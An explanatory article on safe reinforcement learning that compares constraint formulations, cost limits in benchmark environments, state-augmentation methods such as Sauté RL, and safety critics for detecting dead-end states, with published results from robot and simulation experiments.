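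On the real robot, the trained policies crossed stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body in 79 percent of attempts, and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 percent of the time. They often would not climb the stairs sideways. In another version, Chane-Sane and colleagues replaced the reward for following the commanded speed with another constraint. These policies succeeded in 91 percent of attempts but exceeded the torque limit 1.7 percent of the time. Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that these policies were more likely to try unsafe movements to meet the speed constraint.

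### How test environments mark unsafe states

The table lists common test environments, with the limits that Mani and colleagues and Sun and colleagues use.

| Environment | Unsafe event | Does the episode end? | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym, PointGoal1 | Being in a hazardous region | No | 10 (Mani), 25 (Sun) |
| Safety Gym, CarGoal1 | Being in a hazardous region | No | 50 (Sun) |
| Safety Gym, PointButton1 | Hazards, moving objects, wrong buttons | No | 10 (Mani) |
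| SafeMetaDrive | Collision | Evidently not | 1 (Mani) |
| AdroitHandPen | Dropping the pen | In effect, since only one cost is possible | 0.1 (Mani) |
| MuJoCo robots (Ant, Hopper, Walker2d) | Falling | In effect, since only one cost is possible | 0.1 (Mani) |

With SafeMetaDrive's cost limit of 1, a collision should not end the episode. If the first collision ended it, the total cost could never exceed 1, so every policy would satisfy the limit.

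The limits in the last column mean different things. Mani and colleagues treat a dropped pen or a fallen robot as irrecoverable, so an episode's total cost is at most 1. Without discounting, a limit of 0.1 then lets the agent fail in one episode out of ten, by Geibel and Wysotzki's result. In PointGoal1, a limit of 10 allows ten units of cost in every episode.

Mani and colleagues would have preferred no failures with the pen, but agents trained with a limit of 0 learned nothing about the task. With a limit of 0.01, a CPO agent learned not to move the hand.

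Researchers disagree on the cost limit even within one environment, using both 25 and 10 for PointGoal1. Zhang and colleagues use 0.1 for a similar Safety Gym task and five others, including driving and flying a quadrotor, but they apply it to the discounted future cost from every state. Sun and colleagues state a limit of 25 but train with 0, ending each episode at the first cost. In the car task, this gave higher rewards and lower costs than letting the agent incur costs up to the limit and track how much remained. They acknowledge that it fails in tasks where the agent can't succeed without incurring some cost. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers a unified benchmark, but results on a shared task are comparable only if researchers also agree on the limit and on when an episode ends.

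These choices can change which algorithm looks best. In 2025, Mani and colleagues compared four existing methods, without their own steps-to-cost model, and averaged the results over five training runs.

| Method | Pen task: failures in training | Driving: total cost in training | PointGoal1: cost per 1,000 steps | PointGoal1: final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 | 2,715 | 16.1 | 6.3 |
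| TRPO-PID | 6,629 | 2,471 | 10.9 | 3.0 |
| Sauté RL | 9,100 | 10,170 | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| CRPO | 5,752 | 2,966 | 15.8 | 7.5 |

TRPO-PID is the damped multiplier method of Stooke and colleagues, and CRPO alternates between raising the reward and reducing the cost. Sauté RL adds the remaining cost budget to the state. It had the lowest cost in PointGoal1 and the highest in the pen and driving tasks. Mani and colleagues suggest that this is because the remaining budget doesn't change until the first violation. An agent that has used 6 of its 10 units in PointGoal1 can become more careful, but in the pen task the budget changes only after the pen has fallen.

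The same applies to the 2026 result of Yu and colleagues, whose method stayed within its cost budget in every test. How hard that was depends on the size of the budgets and on whether an episode continues after the agent incurs a cost.

In the 2023 version of *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse and colleagues altered PointGoal1 so that any collision with a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1. Otherwise, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the goal moves to a new place each time the agent reaches it. They compared four methods over ten runs each: TRPO (which ignores costs), TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, CPO, and TRPO with their learned penalty.

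The first three agents earned high returns but continued to fail often, and their episodes were short. Nangue Tasse and colleagues conclude that these agents had learned to head quickly for the goal along routes likely to end in a collision. The agent with the learned penalty failed far less often and still learned to reach the goal. Its returns were lower, partly because the task also rewards every movement towards the goal, and a detour reduces that reward.

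With this ending rule, the expected undiscounted cost equals the failure rate, so the cost limit of 0 required the constrained agents never to collide. They didn't meet it, so the experiment is good evidence that these methods struggle with a limit of 0. It is weaker evidence about the original PointGoal1, where an agent can cross the edge of a hazard, incur a small cost and carry on to the goal. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty applies only to unsafe states that end the episode, so they had to change the environment to run this comparison.

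## What counts as a constraint violation

In the original PointGoal1, where Mani and colleagues set a cost limit of 10, an agent can enter an unsafe state without breaking the constraint. "Violation" can refer to three different events. The agent may enter an unsafe state, which an observer can see at a single step. It may exceed the limit within one episode, which an observer can check only by adding up the costs. Or the policy's expected cost may exceed the limit, which an observer cannot determine from one episode. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 12 in one episode and nothing in the next nine. It exceeds the limit in the first episode, but its average cost is 1.2 per episode. The usual constrained MDP limits only the expected cost, so by that standard the policy appears to be well within the limit.

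### The constraints and their formulas

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways to write a safety constraint. The main differences are whether the limit applies to a whole episode or to each step, and whether it applies on average or with a stated probability. Let cₜ be the cost at step t, and let W be the total cost of an episode:

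W = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

These are the most common constraints, including one that the survey leaves out, conditional value at risk:

- Expected cumulative cost: E[W] ≤ d.
- Cost at every step: E[cₜ] ≤ εₜ for every t or, more strictly, P(cₜ ≤ εₜ) = 1 for every t. The limit can change over time, as a speed limit does during a drive.
- Chance constraint: P(the agent enters an unsafe state at any step) ≤ δ. Another version limits the chance of an expensive episode, P(W > d) ≤ δ.
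- Satisfaction with probability one, or "almost surely": P(W ≤ d) = 1.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR): the mean of W over the worst fraction q of episodes is at most d.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give a formula for CVaR, which in this notation is

CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[max(W − ν, 0)] / q }

The best ν is the cost at which the worst fraction q of episodes begins. With q = 1, CVaR is the average cost, and as q shrinks towards 0, it approaches the cost of the worst possible episode. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues) uses "CVaR" for a different quantity, the expected excess over the limit, E[max(W − d, 0)].

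### Two policies with the same expected cost

Suppose policy A incurs a cost of 1 in every episode, while policy B incurs a cost of 25 in 4 percent of episodes and 0 in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 1. The table compares them under a cost limit of 1 and, for the chance constraints, a probability limit of 5 percent.

| Constraint | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 1 | Met (1) | Met (1) |
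| Total cost at most 1 with probability one | Met | Broken in 4% of episodes |
| Chance of a total cost above 1 at most 5% | Met (0%) | Met (4%) |
| Chance of any cost at all at most 5% | Broken (100%) | Met (4%) |
| Mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes at most 1 | Met (1) | Broken (20) |
| Cost at most 1 at every step | Met | Met if the 25 units fall on 25 separate steps, broken if they fall on one |

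The worst 5 percent of B's episodes are the 4 percent with a cost of 25 and another 1 percent with a cost of 0, so their mean cost is 0.04 × 25 / 0.05 = 20. The expected excess that Jiang and colleagues use is 0 for A and 0.04 × 24 = 0.96 for B.

A designer who limits the chance of any cost would therefore accept B and reject A, while one who limits CVaR would do the opposite. A limit on expected cost can't distinguish the two policies, but it restricts how often a very bad episode can happen. Costs are never negative, so if the average is at most 1, at most 1 episode in 25 can cost 25 or more, and B reaches that bound.

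Agents trained with an expected-cost limit can end up with policies like B. Sootla and colleagues designed a simulated double pendulum task in which better performance incurs more safety cost. Agents trained with CPO and with a Lagrangian method learned to prioritize the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Both met the limit on average, but their costs varied widely between episodes, and in some episodes they behaved much like an agent trained with no limit.

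### Matching the constraint to the harm

A and B are about equally bad when the harm is wear. If each unit of cost removes the same amount of rubber from a robot's gripper, A removes 1,000 units in 1,000 episodes, and B removes about 1,000, give or take 155. An expected-cost limit suits this case because the harm adds up across episodes and its timing makes little difference.

The same is true of energy use if the designer is worried about the electricity bill, but not if a battery has to last for a whole trip. Jiang and colleagues mention one such application, an electric car that has to reach its destination quickly without much risk of getting stranded. If the battery holds 10 units, B runs out on 4 percent of trips and A never does. The designer should then limit the total cost of each trip, either with probability one or with a small allowed chance of running out.

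For collisions, the choice depends on what a unit of cost represents. If every contact costs 1 and all contacts are minor, A touches something on every trip and B has 24 clean trips out of 25, so B does better under a limit on the chance of any collision. If the cost measures the force of the impact, A scrapes a bumper on every trip and B has a serious crash on one trip in 25. A CVaR limit then rules out B, and so does a limit on the force at each step. Neither of these limits can account for force if the cost is only 0 or 1 per step, because the cost signal doesn't record it.

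If each unit is a death, neither policy is acceptable, and the natural limit is 0. Most of the distinctions disappear at that limit because costs can't be negative, so an average of 0 requires a cost of 0 in every episode, except with probability zero. An expected-cost limit of 0, a probability-one limit of 0 and a chance constraint with δ = 0 therefore permit the same policies. Sootla and colleagues give the example of landing a plane, where a 99 percent chance of success may not be enough because one landing in a hundred would fail on average.

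But in many environments no policy has a risk of exactly 0, so the designer has to choose a small δ and justify it. A limit near 0 is also hard to learn from. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent can easily break such a limit when an episode has thousands of steps, and that a total for the whole episode doesn't show which action caused the violation. They say the agent often either stops improving or still exceeds the limit.

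### Which constraints convert into which

Wachi and colleagues say that one formulation can be transformed into another if every constraint in the first has a counterpart in the second that permits the same policies. They call one constraint a conservative approximation of another if every policy that satisfies the first constraint also satisfies the second.

A list of unsafe states converts exactly into a cost function, with a cost of 1 in the listed states and 0 elsewhere. A chance constraint has only a conservative approximation, which relies on the fact that the risk is never higher than the expected undiscounted cost:

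P(unsafe at any step) ≤ Σ P(unsafe at step t) = E[number of unsafe steps]

Replacing a 5 percent limit on risk with an expected-cost limit of 0.05 may exclude many acceptable policies. Suppose a policy enters a hazard in 4 percent of episodes and spends 25 steps there each time, at a cost of 1 per step. Its risk is within the 5 percent limit, but its expected cost is 1, which is 20 times the cost limit.

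Limits on a whole episode and limits on each step are connected through the remaining budget, η. It starts at d and changes after every step:

η₀ = d, ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − cₜ) / γ

The total cost stays within d exactly when cₜ ≤ ηₜ at every step. The remaining budget is divided by γ at each step because later costs count for less. With a limit of 10 and γ = 0.99, an agent that incurs no cost for ten steps then has a budget of about 11.1, measured in costs at that step.

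Wachi and colleagues conclude that a cumulative limit can always be transformed into per-step limits, which is correct only if the per-step limits may depend on what the agent has already done. Suppose an episode has two steps, a cumulative limit of 1 and no discount. The agent may incur a cost of 1 at either step, so per-step limits fixed in advance would both have to be at least 1. They would then also permit a cost of 1 at both steps, for a total of 2.

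For a limit that must hold with probability one, the agent can solve this by tracking its budget. For an expected-cost limit, the per-step limit in the conversion is the average remaining budget under the policy. This average depends on the policy, so a designer can't write down the per-step limit before choosing a policy.

Zhang and colleagues note that if the expected cost at each step is at most (1 − γ)d, the expected discounted total is at most d. With γ = 0.99 and d = 1, the limit is 0.01 per step. Meeting this limit at every step is sufficient to keep the total within d but far from necessary, because policy A, which incurs its whole cost in one step, would break the per-step limit.

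The survey gives no conversion between limits on averages and limits that hold with probability one, but some implications are easy to see. If every episode costs at most d, so does the average, but B shows that the reverse is false. A limit on CVaR is between the two in strictness. If the worst 5 percent of episodes have a mean cost of at most d, then at most 5 percent of episodes can cost more than d.

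A limit on expected cost at each step can also miss rare but large violations. If B incurs all 25 units in one particular step, its expected cost at that step is 1, the same as for a policy that always incurs 1 there. In *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore aim to keep the highest cost of any step in the episode within a limit with high probability. Their method adds the highest cost so far, M, to the state and counts only increases in it, max(cₜ − M, 0). If the costs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the increases are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, which add up to the maximum of 0.9. This turns the maximum into a sum, which existing methods for cumulative costs can handle more easily.

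Zhao and colleagues require the mean of this maximum plus k times its variance to stay within the limit. A larger k gives more certainty. For B with all 25 units in one step, the mean is 1 and the variance is 24, so k = 1 gives a bound of 25, above a limit of 1. With k = 0, the constraint limits only the expectation, and B would pass.

The choice of cost signal can also change what a constraint means. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) limits the probability that the agent reaches a forbidden state before a goal. It writes this probability as the expected sum of κ(s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads directly into a forbidden state. At the river, taking the bridge then costs 0.1 every time, instead of 1 on the one crossing in ten that ends in a fall. The expected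 cost is 0.1 either way, but a requirement that the cost be at most 0.1 with probability one permits the bridge if the cost is κ and forbids it if the cost is 1 per fall. A claim that a policy is safe "with probability one" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the cost measures.

The available software narrows the choice of constraint. According to Wachi and colleagues, the algorithms in widely used libraries mostly enforce a limit on cumulative cost, either in expectation or with probability one.

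### Adding the remaining budget to the state

An agent that has to stay within its cost limit in every episode may need to know how much cost it has already accumulated. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, illustrate this with a robot that can take either of two intersecting safe paths through a hazard. Suppose one path costs 8 up to the crossing and the other costs 2. From there, a quick route costs another 8 and a slow one costs 2. With a limit of 10, the robot can take the quick route only if it arrived by the lower-cost path. If it knows only its position, it can't tell which path it took, so it has to take the slow route every time.

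They argue that the budget is often crucial for limits on average cost too. That seems too strong for the best possible policy. Feinberg and Shwartz showed, as described earlier, that some optimal policy for an expected-cost limit depends only on the ordinary state, at least when rewards and costs share a discount. If the robot arrives by each path half the time and tosses a coin at the crossing, its average cost is exactly 10, and it takes the quick route as often as a robot that tracks its budget. A quarter of its episodes cost 16, but a limit on the average allows this. The budget may still help an agent learn. Sootla and colleagues report more stable training when they track it and also adjust the limit along the way, starting from a strict one.

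Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented") uses the budget to enforce a limit with probability one. It adds the remaining budget to the state and updates it by the rule given above for η. While the budget is zero or more, the agent receives its usual reward, but once the budget is negative, the reward becomes minus infinity. Any policy with a finite expected return must then stay within the limit with probability one, so the problem no longer needs a separate constraint. Only the environment changes, so the designer can keep an ordinary learning algorithm.

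A program can't learn from infinite values, so Sootla and colleagues replace them with a large finite penalty, n. They prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite version as n grows. For any particular n, however, this is again a penalty method, and the penalty must be large enough. At the river with a limit of 0, the total penalty for a fall would have to exceed 30, as before. On the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more of them. Sootla and colleagues attribute this increase to numerical problems.

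They also removed each part of the method in turn. Without the penalty, the agent behaved much like one trained with no limit. Without the budget in its state, the agent on the double pendulum left part of the budget unused, apparently as a precaution, and did worse at the task. On a single pendulum, removing the budget from the state made little difference, because every episode started from almost the same position and the agent had used about the same amount by any given step.

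Because the limit is the starting value of the budget, a designer can change it after training. Agents trained with a limit of 60 did about as well at limits of 40 and 80 as agents trained for those limits, though they had some episodes with unusually high cost. Training with limits drawn at random between 5 and 100 made the agents safer.

On the single pendulum, the Sauté agents stayed within the limit in every test episode, while Lagrangian methods and CPO exceeded it in some. Sootla and colleagues describe the Sauté policies as safe with probability one, but they tested five training runs on 100 episodes each, and 500 episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of about 0.6 percent. In Safety Gym, the Sauté agents exceeded the limit in a few episodes. Their average task performance was also lower there, because in a few episodes they prioritized safety over the task.

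### Penalising only the episodes that exceed the limit

Jiang and colleagues also add the cost so far to the state, but they use it to handle softer limits. They subtract λ times an episode's total cost from its return only if the episode exceeds the limit. A Lagrangian method penalizes every unit of cost, including those the limit allows.

In their example, an agent can take one of three routes. Two have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and the third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The cost limit is 4. Under a Lagrangian penalty, the third route is best only if 3 − 3λ is greater than 8 − 5λ, so λ must exceed 2.5. Under the new penalty, the third route has no penalty, so it is best if 3 is greater than 8 − 5λ, which is true for any λ above 1.

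The example is less convincing as a criticism of probability-one limits. Jiang and colleagues require the agent to take each route at least 10 percent of the time, so both penalties lead to an expected return of 4. They exempt Sauté RL, which always takes the third route for a return of 3, and call it too conservative. But with the penalties, the agent earns more only because the 10 percent rule forces it onto routes that exceed the limit. If the limit applies only to the expected cost, the best policy takes the third route half the time, with an expected cost of 4 and a return of 5.5, and neither penalty leads to this policy.

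A large enough λ provably always gives a policy that meets the expected-cost limit, though not necessarily the best one. As λ grows without bound, the method becomes equivalent to imposing a limit that no episode may exceed. On a Safety Gymnasium navigation task with a limit of 15, an agent trained with this method earned about as much reward as CPO but met the limit, while CPO exceeded it.

### When the budget carries no warning

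Mani and colleagues hypothesize that Sauté RL does poorly in the pen task because its budget gives no warning before the first drop. Sauté RL averaged about 9,100 failures and CPO averaged 6,667, but the gap is less certain than these averages suggest. Over five training runs, failures varied by about 2,557 either way for Sauté RL and 363 for CPO, so the two ranges overlap slightly. Sootla and colleagues also state that Sauté RL doesn't address violations during training, which are what this comparison counts.

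The two methods also solved different problems, although both had a limit of 0.1. CPO applies this limit to the expected cost, which allows occasional drops, while Sauté RL applies it to every episode, so even one drop of the pen, with a cost of 1, violates it. This difference doesn't explain the extra failures by itself, since one might expect a stricter constraint to make the agent more cautious. But it does mean that the same limit in two rows of a results table can represent different constraints.

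Mani and colleagues have some evidence for their hypothesis. When they gave the Sauté agent an estimate of how many steps away the next cost was, its failures in the pen task fell to about 6,316. In the driving task, the same estimate reduced its total cost only from 10,170 to 8,682, still more than three times CPO's 2,715. The missing warning is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

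## Recognising danger before the failure

In the pen task, the remaining budget changes only after the pen has fallen. Cost signals and terminations usually come this late because they mark the failure rather than the earlier decision that made it unavoidable.

Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. If it is only 30 m away, it will hit the wall at 10 m/s after 2 seconds, even under full braking. Its cost stays at 0 until the collision, but the agent made the decisive mistake half a second before reaching the 30 m point, when it passed the 40 m mark without braking.

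The danger depends on the car's speed as well as its distance from the wall. At 10 m/s, the same car can stop in 10 m, so it is safe at 30 m. In general, the car is in a dead-end state whenever it is less than v²/10 metres from the wall, where v is its speed in m/s.

### Degrees of danger

In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues proposed definitions for industrial plants. They call a transition fatal if its reward is below a threshold τ. A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow. A state is critical if it isn't supercritical but has at least one action that is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe.

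Suppose the car chooses every tenth of a second whether to brake or hold its speed. At 20 m/s it covers 2 m per step. The state is safe at 50 m from the wall and supercritical at 39 m. At 41 m it is critical, because the car can still stop if it brakes at once, but holding its speed for one more step takes it to 39 m. A warning is useful only if it comes by the time the car reaches 41 m.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term dead end only for what Thomas and colleagues call an irrecoverable state, which leads to failure whatever the agent does. This narrower definition makes no difference for the car, but it does where chance is involved. In the small MDP of Lee and colleagues, the safest policy still fails 59 percent of the time from s₁. Both ordinary states are therefore supercritical, but neither is a dead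 end in the narrow sense, since the agent may still reach the goal.

In control theory, the viability kernel is the set of all states from which an agent can avoid failure forever. For the car, it contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves enough room to stop. Someone who knows the dynamics can compute the kernel by starting with all states that aren't failures and repeatedly removing those in which no action is certain to keep the agent in the remaining set, until there are none left to remove. A learning agent doesn't know the dynamics, so it has to estimate the kernel's boundary from experience.

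Hans and colleagues tested their definitions on a simplified gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but it can also cause a humming in the combustion chamber that damages the turbine. At each step the agent can raise or lower the fuel level f by 0.05 or keep it, and the humming h and the reward r then follow from the new fuel level:

h ← max(2fh, f/5), r = 4f² − ((h − f/5) / 5)²

Strong humming grows while the fuel is above 0.5 and fades below it. A reward under −1 is fatal. Suppose the fuel is at 0.9 and the humming at 3. The reward for arriving in this state is about 2.9, while the best policy averages 1.166. But even if the agent lowers the fuel at every step from here, its next three rewards are 1.9, 0.0 and −3.6, the last of which is fatal. Using more fuel would only make the humming grow faster, so the state is supercritical despite its high reward.

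To explore safely, the agent needs a backup policy that can lead it out of critical states. Hans and colleagues learn one by replacing the usual sum of rewards with the lowest reward still to come:

Q_min(s, a) = min over s′ of min{ r, max over a′ of Q_min(s′, a′) }

A separate safety function estimates the lowest reward that would follow an action if a backup policy took over afterwards. The estimate isn't discounted, so a fatal reward three steps ahead counts in full. The agent tries only actions that this function rates as safe, and explores outwards from its starting state.

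In one experiment, the backup policy was a fixed rule that raised the fuel when it was below 0.4 and lowered it when it was above. In another, the agent learned the backup policy from 324 transitions recorded by a teacher. Neither agent made a fatal transition, and the data they collected were good enough to train policies with average rewards between 1.132 and 1.166. The agent with the learned backup explored a smaller area because the short demonstration had produced a less safe backup policy, which made many actions look unsafe too early. Both experiments relied on someone who already knew how to run the turbine safely, and the simulation has only two state variables and no randomness.

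### Whether the agent can get back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety by whether the agent can get back from where it goes, and this definition needs no label for failure. By the same reasoning, a skier avoids a slope that leads into a valley without a lift, even if nothing in the valley would cause an injury. Most exploration algorithms, including R-max, assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. This assumption fails for most physical systems. A helicopter that has crashed, for example, can't return to flight.

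Under one definition, a policy is δ-safe if, after the agent is recalled at a random time T, a return policy would bring it back to its home state with probability at least δ. The probability covers both chance in the environment and the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works.

A state can pass the return test but fail the viability test, or the reverse. A rover at the bottom of a crater may survive there indefinitely, so it is inside the viability kernel, but it fails the return test if it can't climb out. An agent in PointGoal1 can drive through a hazardous region and back to its starting point, so it passes the return test despite the hazard. The return test therefore finds traps that nobody has listed, but it misses harm that doesn't prevent the agent from returning.

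Moldovan and Abbeel argue that safety is a property of policies, not of states or actions, because whether an action is safe depends on how often the policy takes it. Suppose an action has a 10 percent chance of trapping the agent. An agent that takes it once can return with probability 0.9, which satisfies a safety level of 0.8. An agent that takes it three times can return with probability 0.73, which falls short, and one that keeps taking it will eventually be trapped.

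Even when a way back exists, the agent may not know which route to take. In one example, it considers two maps equally likely, and each has a way back that starts with a different move. The definition therefore requires one return policy that works with sufficient probability across the possible maps. Averaging the maps into one doesn't solve the problem, because the average can contain a way back that doesn't exist in one of them.

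Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so the algorithm imposes a stricter condition that it can check efficiently. In a grid world with cells of different heights, the agent can drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. One move is safe with probability 0.8, since only one of five possible heights for an unseen cell would stop the agent from getting back. The stricter condition doubles the estimated chance of failure from 0.2 to 0.4, so the agent makes the move only if δ is 0.6 or lower.

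The larger experiment simulates a rover on a real 2 km by 1 km stretch of Mars, using height data from orbit. The rover can drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but can climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, fell after 15,000 steps.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
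| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 |

Without the constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned less than half as much as the most cautious rover. A rover that checked whether it could get back using only the averaged map did as badly as the unconstrained one, even at a level of 0.98. The results depend on the orbital data, which gave the rover a reasonable idea of the slopes before it drove down them.

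### Critics that estimate risk

An agent without such a model can learn to predict failure from the terminations or costs it has experienced. A safety critic is a network that takes a state and an action and estimates the risk of taking that action. In Recovery RL, the method that hands control to a backup policy when this estimate is too high, Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic on a version of the Bellman equation:

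Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the state s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and the factor 1 − c removes everything after a violation. The result is the discounted risk described earlier.

Each training transition contains a state, an action, the next state and the value of c. After a crash, training raises the estimate for the step before it, then for the step before that, and so on, so a high estimate comes to indicate danger before a crash happens. The estimate is between 0 and 1. To guard against optimistic errors, Thananjeyan and colleagues train two critics and use the higher estimate.

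How early the warning comes depends on the discount factor γ. One navigation task used a γ of 0.8 and an intervention threshold of 0.3. The estimate for a failure that is certain to happen in k steps is 0.8ᵏ, which exceeds 0.3 only when k is 5 or less. In a maze task, with γ at 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, the warning comes only 2 steps ahead. If the car used the navigation settings and held its speed, the warning would come half a second before the crash, 10 m from the wall.

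A higher discount factor γ gives earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that raising it too far spread high estimates of risk over so much of the state space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

Recovery RL uses the critic to choose between two policies. The task policy is trained only to maximise reward, and it proposes an action at each step. If the estimated risk of that action is above the threshold, the agent instead executes an action from the recovery policy, which is trained only to reduce risk. The task policy then learns from the result as if its own proposal had caused it. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed the task, because its training data didn't link its risky proposals to what followed.

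The critic and the recovery policy need examples of failure before training starts. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues repeatedly placed the agent somewhere in the environment and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a simulated gripper has to lift a red block without toppling the objects next to it, they guided the gripper towards the block and added noise to its movements. Of the 20,000 transitions they recorded, 363 contained violations. Recovery RL performed much worse on this task without the pretraining, but 1,000 transitions were enough for good results. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in the simulations, and 3 times on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles.

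In the block task, the recovery policy was in control during at least 95 percent of violations, so in those cases the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the failure. On the surgical robot, which worked from camera images, the recovery policy was in control during none of the violations, so the critic missed every one. This breakdown favours the critic, because a warning that comes too late, such as one 10 m from the wall, counts as a successful prediction and the failure is attributed to the recovery policy.

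Conservative Safety Critics, a 2020 method, also rejects actions whose estimated risk is too high. When Mani and colleagues tested it on two Safety Gym tasks, it kept costs lower than another method that learns from stored experience, but performed worse at the tasks.

### Risk under which policy

A critic can overestimate danger because the agent is still unskilled. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a beginner who drives off a narrow road several times, decides that narrow roads are too dangerous and never practises on them again. An expert could have brought the car back each time. They argue that Recovery RL has this problem because its critic estimates risk under the agent's current behaviour, which is poor early in training.

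The DEA-RRL method estimates the risk if the recovery policy takes over after the proposed action. The training target is c + (1 − c)γV(s′), where V(s′) approximates the risk of the safest actions recorded in the next state. The critic and recovery policy learn from stored data and don't change once the agent starts its task.

Zhang and colleagues prove that such a critic can identify dead ends exactly in deterministic environments. Suppose, as Thomas and colleagues do, that every dead end leads to failure within H steps. Under the best recovery policy, the discounted risk is then 0 in every safe state and at least γᴴ⁻¹ in every dead end. An agent that rejects any action with an estimated risk of γᴴ or more never enters a dead end and can still take every other action.

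For the car at 20 m/s, H is about 40 steps, because a car that starts to brake just inside the 40 m mark takes almost 4 seconds to reach the wall. With γ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.67, which leaves a wide gap between the values of safe states and dead ends. With γ = 0.8 it is about 0.0001, so a tiny error in the critic would put a state on the wrong side of the threshold.

They compared the two methods on Safety Gym tasks and ended every episode at the first violation.

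| Task | Return: Recovery RL | Return: DEA-RRL | Training violations: Recovery RL | Training violations: DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.2 | 14.1 | 408 | 236 |
| CarGoal1 | 1.8 | 15.4 | 1,006 | 786 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 546 | 706 |

DEA-RRL earns a much higher return than Recovery RL in PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, with fewer violations. However, its final policy in CarGoal1 was less safe, failing in 9.1 percent of test episodes compared with 4.3 percent for Recovery RL. In DoggoGoal1, the four-legged robot had more violations in training with DEA-RRL, but its final policy failed in 4.8 percent of test episodes, compared with 22 percent for Recovery RL. Besides differing in whose risk the critic measures, Recovery RL keeps updating its critic during the task, and Zhang and colleagues think the resulting instability also hurt its performance.

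The violation counts exclude violations in the stored data. Half of that data's 2 million transitions came from an agent trained without constraints and half from random actions. Zhang and colleagues added the random half because the trained agent's failures were too similar.

### Counting the steps to the next cost

The steps-to-cost model of Mani and colleagues predicts how soon a failure might come, and the agent receives this prediction as part of its state. At the end of each episode, a program labels every state with the number of actions the agent took between that state and an unsafe one. If a crash happens at step 100, the state at step 95 gets the label 5. If the episode contains no unsafe state, every state gets the maximum label, called the safety horizon Hₛ.

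The researchers set Hₛ to 80 in Safety Gym and 40 elsewhere, and grouped the steps into bins of 4. With a horizon of 40, the network therefore takes a state and returns ten probabilities that add up to 1. Its loss for a state s with label δ is

L = −log S_δ(s)

where S_δ(s) is the probability it gave to the correct bin. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Unlike a safety critic, the model doesn't learn from its own estimates for the next state, because the program reads the labels directly from finished episodes.

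A distribution also gives more information than a single risk estimate. Suppose the agent has failed after 2 steps on half of its visits to a state and stayed safe on the other half. The distribution can show both outcomes, while an average would suggest a failure at some distance in between, which never happened.

The policy then receives the ordinary state together with these probabilities. If the agent sees camera images, the program attaches the probabilities to the features that the network extracts from them. No rule blocks a risky action, so the agent has to learn how to use the probabilities.

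The model's output depends only on the state, so a large enough policy network could in principle work it out alone. The remaining budget in Sauté RL, by contrast, adds information about the past. The model's benefit has to come from making learning easier, as in Island Navigation, where the agent did much better once it received its distance from the water.

Mani and colleagues added the model to the four methods compared earlier. Each entry shows the average over five training runs, first without the model and then with it.

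| Method | Pen task: failures in training | Driving: total cost in training | PointGoal1: cost per 1,000 steps | PointGoal1: final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 → 4,797 | 2,715 → 1,997 | 16.1 → 14.9 | 6.25 → 11.63 |
| TRPO-PID | 6,629 → 5,311 | 2,471 → 2,001 | 10.9 → 10.7 | 2.96 → 7.31 |
| Sauté RL | 9,100 → 6,316 | 10,170 → 8,682 | 10.8 → 10.5 | 3.63 → 4.46 |
| CRPO | 5,752 → 4,626 | 2,966 → 2,889 | 15.8 → 15.1 | 7.49 → 10.49 |

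Every average improved, but by very different amounts. In PointGoal1, CPO's return almost doubled, while its cost fell by only about 7 percent. The cost limit there was 10 per episode of up to 1,000 steps, and all four methods still exceeded it on average during training. The model mostly helped agents in PointGoal1 do more of the task at about the same level of danger. In the pen task, CPO had 28 percent fewer failures, a difference larger than the spread between runs. CRPO's cost in the driving task changed by far less than the spread between runs, though its success rate rose from 22 to 53 percent.

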